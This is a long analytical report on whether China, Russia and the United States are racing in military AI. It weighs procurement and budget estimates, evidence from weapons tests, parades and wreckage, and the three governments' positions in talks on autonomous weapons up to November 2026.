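Some people argue that counting only defence spending is misleading for China, because civilian money also serves the armed forces. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China draws private firms and universities into work for the military. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), President Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. Deng Xiaoping's earlier policy, begun in 1978, had mainly encouraged arms makers to produce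 civilian goods. Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but its aims for the defence industry appear unchanged.

The PLA's payments to private suppliers under ordinary contracts are the easiest to classify, because they count as defence spending whatever the supplier's origins. Most of the 273 AI suppliers that CSET identified in 2020 were private technology companies founded after 2010. Many had also received capital, equipment or staff from the state, and this support is harder to classify. For example, Hunan Gaozhi Technology, which sells cameras and video-analysis equipment, received $110,000 in 2018 from a provincial fund for military-civil fusion. Two years later the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences hired it to write simulation software for "intelligent satellites". The provincial grant may have helped the company become a military supplier,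 but a study of military contracts would not include it.

Larger sums go through guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts up some capital, invites companies and other investors to add more, and buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand of these funds, with announced targets totaling over $1.7 trillion. These targets help explain why people believe China is investing enormous sums in AI.

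Acharya and Arnold estimated that guidance funds spent far less on AI than their announced targets might suggest. They found 48 funds that plausibly had AI among their interests, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, and at that rate these 48 would have raised at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, a fast pace for such funds, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018 on technologies of all kinds. On generous assumptions, $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI businesses. This amount includes private investors' money and covers factories, salaries and consumer products, so only an unknown fraction could have produced anything for the armed forces.

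Military-civil fusion therefore justifies a wider margin of error around Chinese defence figures, but not adding the whole civilian AI economy to them. A fair comparison would treat both countries the same way. American software companies that sell to the Pentagon also draw on private investment and civilian research grants, and hardly anyone adds that money to the US military budget.

### The newer contract studies

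McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, assembled a larger and more recent set of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a large language model, and checked some results by hand. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million. By comparison, the Pentagon committed $557 million to AI contracts in the single year to August 2023, according to a Brookings Institution count reported by TIME.

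The average Chinese contract was worth about $256,000, close to the average in 2020. If the notices without a price had a similar average value, the whole set would be worth about $730 million, or roughly $365 million a year. That is about three times the equivalent figure for 2020, but it doesn't show that spending tripled, because the two teams collected their notices differently and the newer study's definition of AI-related work includes virtual reality, smart manufacturing and test equipment.

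Comparisons within the newer set are safer. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent, although the paper gives it as 16. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. An increase of that size is consistent with the PLA steadily buying more AI. It does not look like a crash programme, though one could be under way in secret.

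Of the 338 organisations in the study that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than any other group, but these were worth only $100.8 million. State-owned companies won $242.9 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Private firms have entered the market, but most of the visible money still goes to the established arms industry.

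In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 rather than its contract awards. They found that the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists drone swarms and deepfake tools. These requests are better evidence of intentions than of spending, because the PLA may cancel a purchase, receive no acceptable bid, or buy a single prototype.

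### What pushes the figures down or up

Secrecy is the most obvious reason the contract studies might undercount spending. About 12 per cent of the award notices in the 2020 collection were marked confidential or secret, and these probably accounted for a larger share of the money. Some programmes will have produced no notice at all. The PLA also decides which notices to publish and can withdraw them later. McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of notices from the first four months of 2023, which lowers their count whatever the cause. According to the Pentagon, China's official defence budget also omits several major categories of military spending.

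Prices are lower in China, so a given sum buys more engineers and drones there than in the United States. A footnote in *Harnessed Lightning* overstates the difference, putting the purchasing power of the yuan at more than four times that of the dollar. Four is roughly the number of yuan needed to buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. A dollar then exchanged for nearly seven yuan, so money went about 1.6 times as far in China. On that basis, $1.6 billion of Chinese spending would match roughly $2.6 billion of American spending. Even this adjustment is probably too large for AI, because the PLA's suppliers relied heavily on imported processors, many of them from the American company Nvidia, and these cost Chinese buyers no less.

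Spending may also be becoming a less reliable measure of capability. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes PLA purchases of tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models for free, so an army can get a capable model and pay only for the computers and the work of adapting it.

Other errors inflate the figures. Suppliers have every reason to call a product "intelligent", and a keyword search will count it whether or not it uses AI. A drone contract may pay mostly for an airframe and an engine, as in the American budget. Counting civilian research or guidance funds as military spending can add billions. Nobody knows the size of these errors or of the effects of secrecy, so analysts cannot assume that the two cancel out.

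### Does China spend as much as the United States?

CSET's summary of *Harnessed Lightning* called the PLA's investment in AI "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence* reported that China could be spending "as much or even more". Only about 22 of the PLA's 273 suppliers were subject to American trade restrictions, but the newspaper mistakenly wrote that only 22 were free of them.

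The case for parity rested on an estimate that China spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. For the United States, Fedasiuk and colleagues cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese contracts included drones, so the fair comparison is with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. China's spending would then have been between a third of America's and slightly more than all of it, and is clearly higher only if American drones are left out.

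The Chinese range is also flawed because its two ends measure different things. The lower end is an estimate of equipment purchases, while the upper end is the 2019 ceiling for military research. Adding the two kinds of spending gives $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion, with some double counting because a few of the equipment contracts paid for research. That is close to the American range, and lower Chinese prices would narrow the gap further. It is therefore reasonable to say that the two countries' military spending on AI and autonomy was of the same order of magnitude around 2020, but the evidence is too weak to say which spent more.

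The evidence on current spending is even weaker. American budget requests for autonomous systems have since grown several times over, and no one has published a new estimate of total Chinese spending using a comparable method. In 2026, researchers told the Times that Chinese spending was comparable with America's. They may be right, but the report gave no calculation that others could check.

### Russia before and during the war

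No public study of Russian contracts is comparable with CSET's, and the pre-war estimates are small. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian armed forces at CNA, an American research organisation, wrote in Defense One in April 2018 that Russia's overall domestic investment in AI was probably about 700 million roubles a year, or $12.5 million. The government later set aside roughly 30 billion roubles for a civilian AI programme from 2021 to 2024, about $100 million a year at the exchange rate of the time. Neither figure measures the defence ministry's spending, and officials set a target for a partly robotic force without publishing its cost.

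Spending billions of dollars on military AI would have been a heavy commitment for Russia in those years. The national defence section of the 2021 budget was about 3.6 trillion roubles, or nearly $50 billion. Even $1 billion would have been 2 per cent of that, and about ten times the annual cost of the civilian programme. Secret spending on that scale was possible, but there is no evidence for it.

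Russia's wartime budget could hide substantial spending on AI. The 2025 plan allocated 13.5 trillion roubles to national defence, almost four times the 2021 figure, and the 2026 plan allocated only slightly less. Roughly a third of federal spending is now classified. One per cent of the 2025 defence figure would be more than $1 billion, and outsiders could not see how it was spent. But the same budget has to pay soldiers and their signing bonuses, compensate families, and replace shells, missiles and armoured vehicles, so its growth is not evidence of how much Russia spends on AI.

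Russia's AI spending is most likely to be found in drones. In 2023 Andrei Belousov, then first deputy prime minister and now defence minister, put the cost of a national drone programme at 696 billion roubles (about $7.7 billion) up to 2030, or about $1.1 billion a year over seven years. The programme is officially civilian, but the factories and engineers it pays for could also serve the armed forces.

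Only part of that spending can be on AI. Russia does not publish the real proportions, but suppose, for illustration, that guidance software and its chip make up a fifth of a drone's price and that one drone in ten has them. AI would then account for 2 per cent of spending on drones, or $22 million a year if the whole programme went on buying them. If every drone had the software and chip, the figure would be $220 million. Buying more drones does not necessarily mean buying more AI. Russian forces have flown many attack drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without AI.

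No publicly available budget line, contract count or leaked document supports the claim that Russia spends billions a year on AI weapons. Analysts could reach such a figure by counting the whole drone programme as AI, or by assuming that a fixed share of the classified budget goes to AI, but the figure would rest on that assumption rather than on evidence of spending.

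## AI weapons seen in parades, tests and combat

Budgets and contracts show what a government plans to buy. To learn what its armed forces actually have, outsiders must look at the weapons themselves, in military parades, manufacturers' footage and the wreckage that enemies recover after a battle.

Some evidence about these weapons is far more reliable than the rest. A maker's claim is the weakest, because the maker wants to sell the weapon. A parade shows that at least a full-size model exists. A recorded test shows some of what the machine can do, but its owner chose the day, the course and the footage. Wreckage is a better guide to what is inside a weapon, because its owner never meant the enemy to have it. Combat use counts as confirmed when the force involved admits it or independent investigators document it. Even then, witnesses who see a drone hit a tank may not know whether a pilot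 or software chose the target.

Officials also describe their rivals' weapons, often anonymously. They may have good intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it, and a frightening rival helps a defence ministry get funding.

### Russia's target for robots

In December 2014 Russia's defence ministry approved a programme to create advanced military robots by 2025, according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014), a reprint from the state news agency Sputnik. Writers have since said that Russia aims to draw 30 per cent of its combat power from robots. Some give 2025 as the deadline and others 2030.

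The evidence suggests that Russia aimed to make 30 per cent of its combat power robotic by 2025. A 2016 blog post from The Dragon's Tales, *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic*, gives that date and says that Russia's Military Industrial Committee had approved the goal. The post would be weak evidence by itself, but *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites a 2017 article in a Russian army journal, which forecast that robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and hardware by 2025. The Times report of April 2026, as carried by The Indian Express, also gives 2025.

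The later date may have come from a Russian description of American plans. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 Russian paper, according to which the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30 per cent of their combat vehicles by 2030. A writer who remembered the percentage could easily have attached the American date to the Russian goal, but this is a guess.

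Whether Russia met the target depends on what counts as a robot. The blog post refers to "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms", while the Times calls the same 30 per cent "autonomous". If remotely piloted drones count, Russia may have exceeded the target. Unmanned systems carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. There is no public evidence that Russia came close if only machines that choose their own targets count.

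Russia's first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. In autumn 2025 President Putin ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) thinks his main aim was to centralise command over them. That September a Ukrainian intelligence official said Russia now wanted 40 per cent of the systems on the battlefield to be unmanned, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output* (2025) reported. The official, who was describing an enemy's plans, gave no date for reaching that share.

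### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best documented test of a Russian combat robot, that of the Uran-9, went badly. The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle about the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon, machine guns and missiles. A human operator was supposed to control it from up to three kilometres away.

The trial of Russia's Uran-9 robot tank in Syria probably began before 2018, the year news reports often give for its failure there. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* says the vehicle arrived in May 2017. A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

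Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, summarised Anisimov's findings in English. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the Uran-9 only from 300 to 500 metres away, at most a sixth of the intended range. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon was unreliable and could fire only when the vehicle stood still, and the sights could not identify targets more than two kilometres away. A translation on the blog btvtinfo (2019) adds that the thermal sight failed twice. (Army Recognition puts the control range at only 33 to 54 metres, but the translation agrees with Bendett.)

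This is strong evidence of the faults, because the researcher who reported them worked for the vehicle's owner, which had good reason to hide them. It is weak evidence about AI, because the parts that failed were the radio link, suspension, gun and optics, and a person did the driving and shooting throughout. The trial may even have strengthened the case for autonomy, since a vehicle that could operate alone would not have been helpless for an hour and a half when the signal dropped. Bendett wrote that Russian designers were already working on electronics to make the Uran-9 more autonomous.

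Anisimov predicted that unmanned ground vehicles would not fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He proposed using them once, against fixed defences, with people close by to repair them. He was too pessimistic about simpler machines. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) describes how, by 2024, both sides in Ukraine were using ground robots to carry out assaults as well as to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

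Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in April 2025 that the army had received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024 and would receive roughly ten times as many in 2025. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* reports his remarks and identifies the Kuryer as the most common model at the front. It is a tracked carrier that can move 200 kilograms, and its operator controls it from 3 to 10 kilometres away. In May 2026 Ukraine began to count destroyed Russian ground robots separately, starting at 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press. That figure comes from one side in the war, but it fits Belousov's claim of mass production. These numbers show that Russia can build many remote-controlled vehicles, but they are little evidence of its progress with AI.

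### The Lancet and what wreckage shows

The Lancet is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Rostec, the state-owned group that owns the drone's maker, announced in February 2021 that Russian forces had tested it in Syria, which is plausible. According to Chatham House, Rostec also proposed flying groups of Lancets as an aerial "minefield" that would attack any intruder it detected.

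Russia has used the Lancet in combat in Ukraine, but its autonomy is much harder to establish. The Times says later versions have autonomous targeting features, and cites two American officials who said Russia is building Lancets that can circle and pick targets by themselves. "Building" could mean anything from a laboratory prototype to a production run.

Wreckage provides some independent evidence of what Russian drones contain. In a study for CSIS, Bondar (2026) identified 705 components relevant to AI. More than half of those recovered from Russian unmanned systems came from companies headquartered in the United States. Many are commercial electronics that anyone can buy for civilian products, which helps explain why trade restrictions have not kept them out.

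A processor of this kind lets a drone analyse its own video without sending it to a pilot. The software might only steady the picture, or it might finish an attack on a vehicle that the pilot has marked. It might also search the ground, recognise something as a tank and attack it without human approval. All three programs could run on the same chip, so finding the chip shows only that autonomy was possible. To learn more, investigators would have to recover the memory intact, get past any encryption and work out when the program was allowed to act alone.

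In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of parts in the V2U, a later Russian attack drone. They included a small Chinese-made computer built around an American Nvidia processor. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets itself. Others can examine the hardware, but the statement about target selection is the agency's interpretation.

Russian officials also make large claims. In August 2024 Vasily Elistratov, a defence official responsible for AI, said that vehicles returning from Ukraine for repair were being fitted with automatic target tracking, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). CSIS reports that the Russian military rates its image and sound analysis software between 6 and 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. By the usual definitions, that range runs from a prototype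 that has worked in realistic conditions to a system proven in operation.

Outside analysts are more cautious. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) found that it was often difficult to tell whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons, even in Ukraine. A US Army paper, T2COM (2025), judged that Russia's AI sector lagged behind its leaders' ambitions because of sanctions, capital flight and the departure of skilled workers. These judgements are compatible with the high Russian rating, because recognising a vehicle in a video is a much narrower task than automating military command. The safest reading is that some Russian drones can finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but it remains unproven whether any routinely choose their own.

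### China: real flights and simulated attacks

China has not fought a major war for decades, so there is no combat record or wreckage of its AI weapons to examine. Most of the public evidence about them comes from displays that China organised.

At the Zhuhai air show in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. A separate animated film showed the drones destroying a missile launcher. The following spring, a civilian university with military ties flew a swarm of 1,000 drones at another show, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. A later media report showed a computer simulation of a similar formation finding and destroying a missile launcher.

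The flights were real and impressive, but both attacks took place only on a screen. Drones can fly in formation without finding anything, because each can follow a path that engineers worked out beforehand, as in a light show. An armed swarm would have to detect targets, divide them among its drones, and reassign them when the enemy shot some drones down or jammed their radios. A convincing test would show the drones doing this without being told where the targets were.

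The combat drones that China paraded in September 2025 passed through central Beijing on trucks, so the audience could judge their size and shape but not how well they flew or how they made decisions. American officials have told the Times that China is also developing software that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. That would be a much greater advance than the Zhuhai flight, but the officials' claim has not been publicly confirmed.

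Chinese military writers are less confident than the displays suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 paper by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers complained of poor military data, inadequate sensors and communications, and weak testing methods, and they doubted that commanders could trust the systems. Researchers sometimes stress obstacles to attract funding, so these complaints are not neutral either. Still, they concern basic requirements for AI in combat and come from people with no obvious wish to make China look weak.

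The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that Chinese military culture, with its central control and mistrust of subordinates, might resist handing decisions to machines. It added that some analysts saw China's lack of recent combat as an advantage, because the PLA could experiment without being tied to old habits. Both arguments are speculative, and parades cannot show whether either is correct.

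### Maven and Replicator

The United States has the best-documented case of military AI in combat. Project Maven began in April 2017, and by December its team was using a prototype in combat, according to the Congressional Research Service. An internal study that year found that Pentagon programmes took an average of 91 months to go from the first comparison of options to a usable system. Comparing the two somewhat overstates Maven's speed, because a prototype is not a finished product, but eight months was still very fast.

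General Shanahan told the Times that the armed forces had been collecting more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. Google worked on Project Maven until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took over in 2019. The project also met resistance inside the military. Members of the team told the Congressional Research Service that units disliked the disruption because they could not always see an immediate benefit.

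By February 2024 the US military was using Maven for much more than sorting footage. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore's statement is strong evidence that Maven has been used in combat, but it does not show how often the software suggested the wrong target or how carefully officers checked its suggestions. Two years after those strikes, American officers were using Maven on a far larger scale against Iran.

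Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. Outsiders cannot check the total because the Pentagon classified some of the systems it had chosen.

The Switchblade 600, one of the first drones selected, sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack. Even full delivery would not have meant thousands of weapons that choose their own targets. As with the Russian robots, the number delivered mainly measures industrial capacity.

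### What an observer cannot see in software

A weapon's appearance reveals little about its AI. In February 2026 Anduril's Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany fighters, switched in mid-air between Anduril's own control software and a program from Shield AI, a rival American company, according to Defense One's *Anduril* (2026). The switch would not have been visible from the ground, and a photograph of the aircraft cannot show which program it will carry in a war.

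The same difficulty affects any attempt to count AI weapons. A software update could give thousands of existing drones the ability to pick their own targets, or remove it, without leaving a visible trace. The rules also matter, since a commander may have a drone that can attack alone and still require a person to approve each strike. Thomas wrote that in 2019 Russian military writers were describing such a rule for ground robots, under which only a human could decide to open fire.

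In combat, a drone that keeps following a moving vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link probably has onboard tracking, though a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable could look much the same in a video. In either case, the drone's behaviour doesn't show whether a person or software chose the vehicle.

Outsiders find it just as hard to judge how well the software works. In 2024 Bloomberg published a rare measure of Maven's accuracy, which it got from American soldiers. People in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Later versions may be far better, but outsiders could not work out their accuracy by watching air strikes. The strike videos that armed forces publish are also a biased sample, because they leave out the mistakes.

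### From the Beijing parade to the Ohio factory

Pentagon officials could not have judged the drones' software from the Beijing parade, which complicates the most popular recent example of an AI arms race, the Times account linking the parade to the early start at Anduril's Ohio factory. If the officials were right that their own programme lagged behind, they must have relied on other intelligence, or else mainly on how many kinds of aircraft China had shown.

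The full sequence gives the parade a smaller role.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The US Air Force narrows its competition to designs by Anduril and General Atomics |
| January 2025 | Anduril announces the Ohio factory, with production due to start in July 2026 |
| Summer 2025 | The workers who will open the production line begin training in California |
| September 2025 | China parades its drones in Beijing |
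| October 2025 | The Fury makes its first flight |
| January 2026 | Anduril names the Fury as the factory's first product |
| March 2026 | Production begins in Ohio |
| June 2026 | The Air Force awards a contract for development and production |
| July 2026 | The first Fury built in Ohio leaves the line |

The contract dates and the first flight come from the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, and the factory's history comes from Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). Anduril had almost certainly chosen the Fury as the factory's first product before China showed its own aircraft at the parade. The company publicly named the Fury four months after the parade, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* reports that a "Fury Launch Team" of 30 employees had started training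 the previous summer.

Only the three-month early start remains to be explained. One unnamed defence official told the Times that it was part of an effort to close the gap with China. That may be true, and pressure of this kind rarely leaves a public record, but several other explanations are at least as good.

Anduril had a strong commercial reason to hurry, whatever China did, because it was trying to win an Air Force order. The Air Force expected to decide on production by the end of September 2026, and a working factory would help persuade it that the company could deliver. Anduril received its contract in June, three months after opening the line, but the timing does not prove that the early start won the order.

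The line was also easy to open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a largely empty building with about 22 workstations, some 30 workers and no robots. The aircraft uses a business-jet engine, and the company says 94 per cent of the aircraft's components are commercially available. Anduril had already built some Furies at its main site in California, as FlightGlobal reported, so it only had to move an existing process to Ohio. The company aimed for about 50 aircraft a year at first and hoped to reach 150, but it did not yet have orders for that many.

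The Air Force had its own reasons to want the drones. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026) links the programme to an Air Force fleet that had shrunk to a historic low. Defense One reported that the Trump administration was also pressing defence companies to invest in American factories. Its interview with Anduril's Jason Levin covers suppliers, costs and production. Neither that article nor the magazine's tour of the plant mentions the parade.

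Evidence, such as a letter, that the Pentagon asked Anduril in late 2025 to bring the date forward would support the Times account, especially if the company's internal schedule changed soon afterwards. It would also help to know whether General Atomics, which was competing for the same order, sped up at the same time. If the schedule moved before September, the parade could not have been the cause. On the public record, the parade may have added some urgency to a project that was already moving quickly, but it is not a good example of one country building a weapon in response to another's.

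There is stronger evidence that the three powers watch one another over longer periods. When Hicks announced Replicator, she said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, although this was a response to China's forces as a whole and not to its AI. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that China's view of American plans and its fear of falling a generation behind had largely shaped its development of military AI. Allik and colleagues found a similar motive in Russia, where military thinkers believed that leading armed forces were pursuing robots and that Moscow had to catch up.

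Maven began three months before China published its national AI plan and several months before Putin's remark about ruling the world, according to the Belfer Center. It therefore cannot have been a reply to either, though the three events of 2017 are often described as moves in a race. Shanahan's explanation was that analysts were overwhelmed by footage, which would have applied even if neither rival had shown any interest in AI.

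## What the three governments have said and signed

Official statements are the most quoted evidence of an AI arms race, but they are easy to make. A leader will sound strong to deter rivals, or peaceful to get trade restrictions lifted, whatever his armed forces are doing. Statements deserve more trust when a government risks something by making them, as when it votes against a popular resolution, or when officials write them as instructions for their own side.

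### Putin's lesson and China's plan

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin told pupils in a televised lesson that AI was the future of all humanity and brought enormous opportunities, but also threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should gain a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge with everyone, as it did with nuclear technology.

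Most retellings leave out the second half of Putin's remarks, in which he treated domination through AI as a danger as well as a prize. His promise to share AI as Russia shares nuclear technology wasn't generous, because Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but keeps its warhead designs secret. Sharing AI in the same way would mean exporting civilian products. He announced no weapon, budget or deadline, and any president might urge schoolchildren to study science, so Russia's target for robotic forces is a better guide to its military intentions.

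China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI plan in July 2017. The plan set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). Most of the plan concerns industry, research and public services. A short passage on military-civil fusion calls for AI to support command decisions, military simulations and defence equipment.

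China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published in July 2017, calls AI a new focus of international competition and notes that developed countries already had AI strategies. The Obama administration had published one nine months earlier. The Chinese plan contains no military budget or list of weapons, but ministries and provinces had to carry it out, so it is better evidence of policy than Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI in a school lesson that September.

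At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". With foreign leaders, he stresses safety. When he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi may well mean both, since an army can want intelligent weapons and still want its officers in charge of them, but his instructions to the party are the better guide to what the PLA will buy.

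### How American strategies describe China

American strategy papers openly name the country's rivals. In 2018 the Pentagon made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority. The summary of its first AI strategy, published in 2019, cited both countries' military investments in AI as a reason to move faster. By 2022 the Pentagon called China its "pacing challenge", meaning the rival it measures its own forces against. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 national plan *Winning the Race*, and in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

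In official documents, U.S. officials say they are reacting to China, but they also need money from Congress. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell computing services to the government. These members may have been right about China, but they also had an interest in more government spending on AI.

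### Which limits each government would accept

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Russia has opposed new rules most consistently. In 2017 its diplomats argued that existing law was sufficient and that it made little sense to ban weapons that had no working examples. The second argument has weakened as weapons have become more autonomous, but Russia still opposes a ban.

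In April 2018, China's delegation said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development or production. Under such a ban, an army could still build and store any number of these weapons, as long as it promised not to use them.

China's definition narrows the ban further. In a position paper that month, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can teach themselves new functions beyond what people expect. If the ban covered only weapons with all five characteristics, China would be giving up almost nothing, because few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off.

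The United States has resisted a treaty under presidents of both parties. Its diplomats argue that the laws of war already apply and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed, though China and Russia did not.

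The three countries' votes on UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons broadly match these positions. The totals come from the United Nations for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, disarmament committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | For |
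| 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2025, disarmament committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The main change came in 2025, after Trump returned to office, when the United States went from supporting these resolutions to opposing them. Supporting the earlier ones had committed Washington to little, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and those were mostly requests for reports and further talks. The 2025 text referred to future negotiations and "the risk of an emerging arms race".

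Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, none of them great powers, also abstained in 2024. They all have reason to fear a Russian attack and may not want to give up a weapon that could help them resist one. A vote against limits, or an abstention, shows that a government wants to keep its options open, but not that it is racing.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the disarmament committee backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This one called for states to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The next month, the convention's 128 members met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, whatever the size of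 the majority.

An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. Members gave the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any binding commitment, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had also forced members to cancel several formal meetings that week. The newspaper did not name China among the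 opponents.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than a decade of discussion governments have agreed to write something down but have not restricted any weapons. The countries that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028.

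### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The best-known agreement between the United States and China on military AI is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed no treaty, and each government published the point in its own account of the meeting.

The commitment was easy to make because the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that either country planned to let a machine launch a nuclear attack. It was also narrow, because it did not mention the software that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to judge a computer's false alarm would still formally be in control. But the two leaders had put the principle on record, so openly abandoning it would do either of them some political harm.

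In 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The text was similar to the Lima commitment, but the United States voted against it, as did Russia, Britain and France, according to the United Nations. China did not vote against it. The text also mentioned the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the opposition, so the US vote does not prove that Washington had abandoned the Lima principle.

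The US-China talks that began in 2026 cover AI more broadly but focus less on its military use. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

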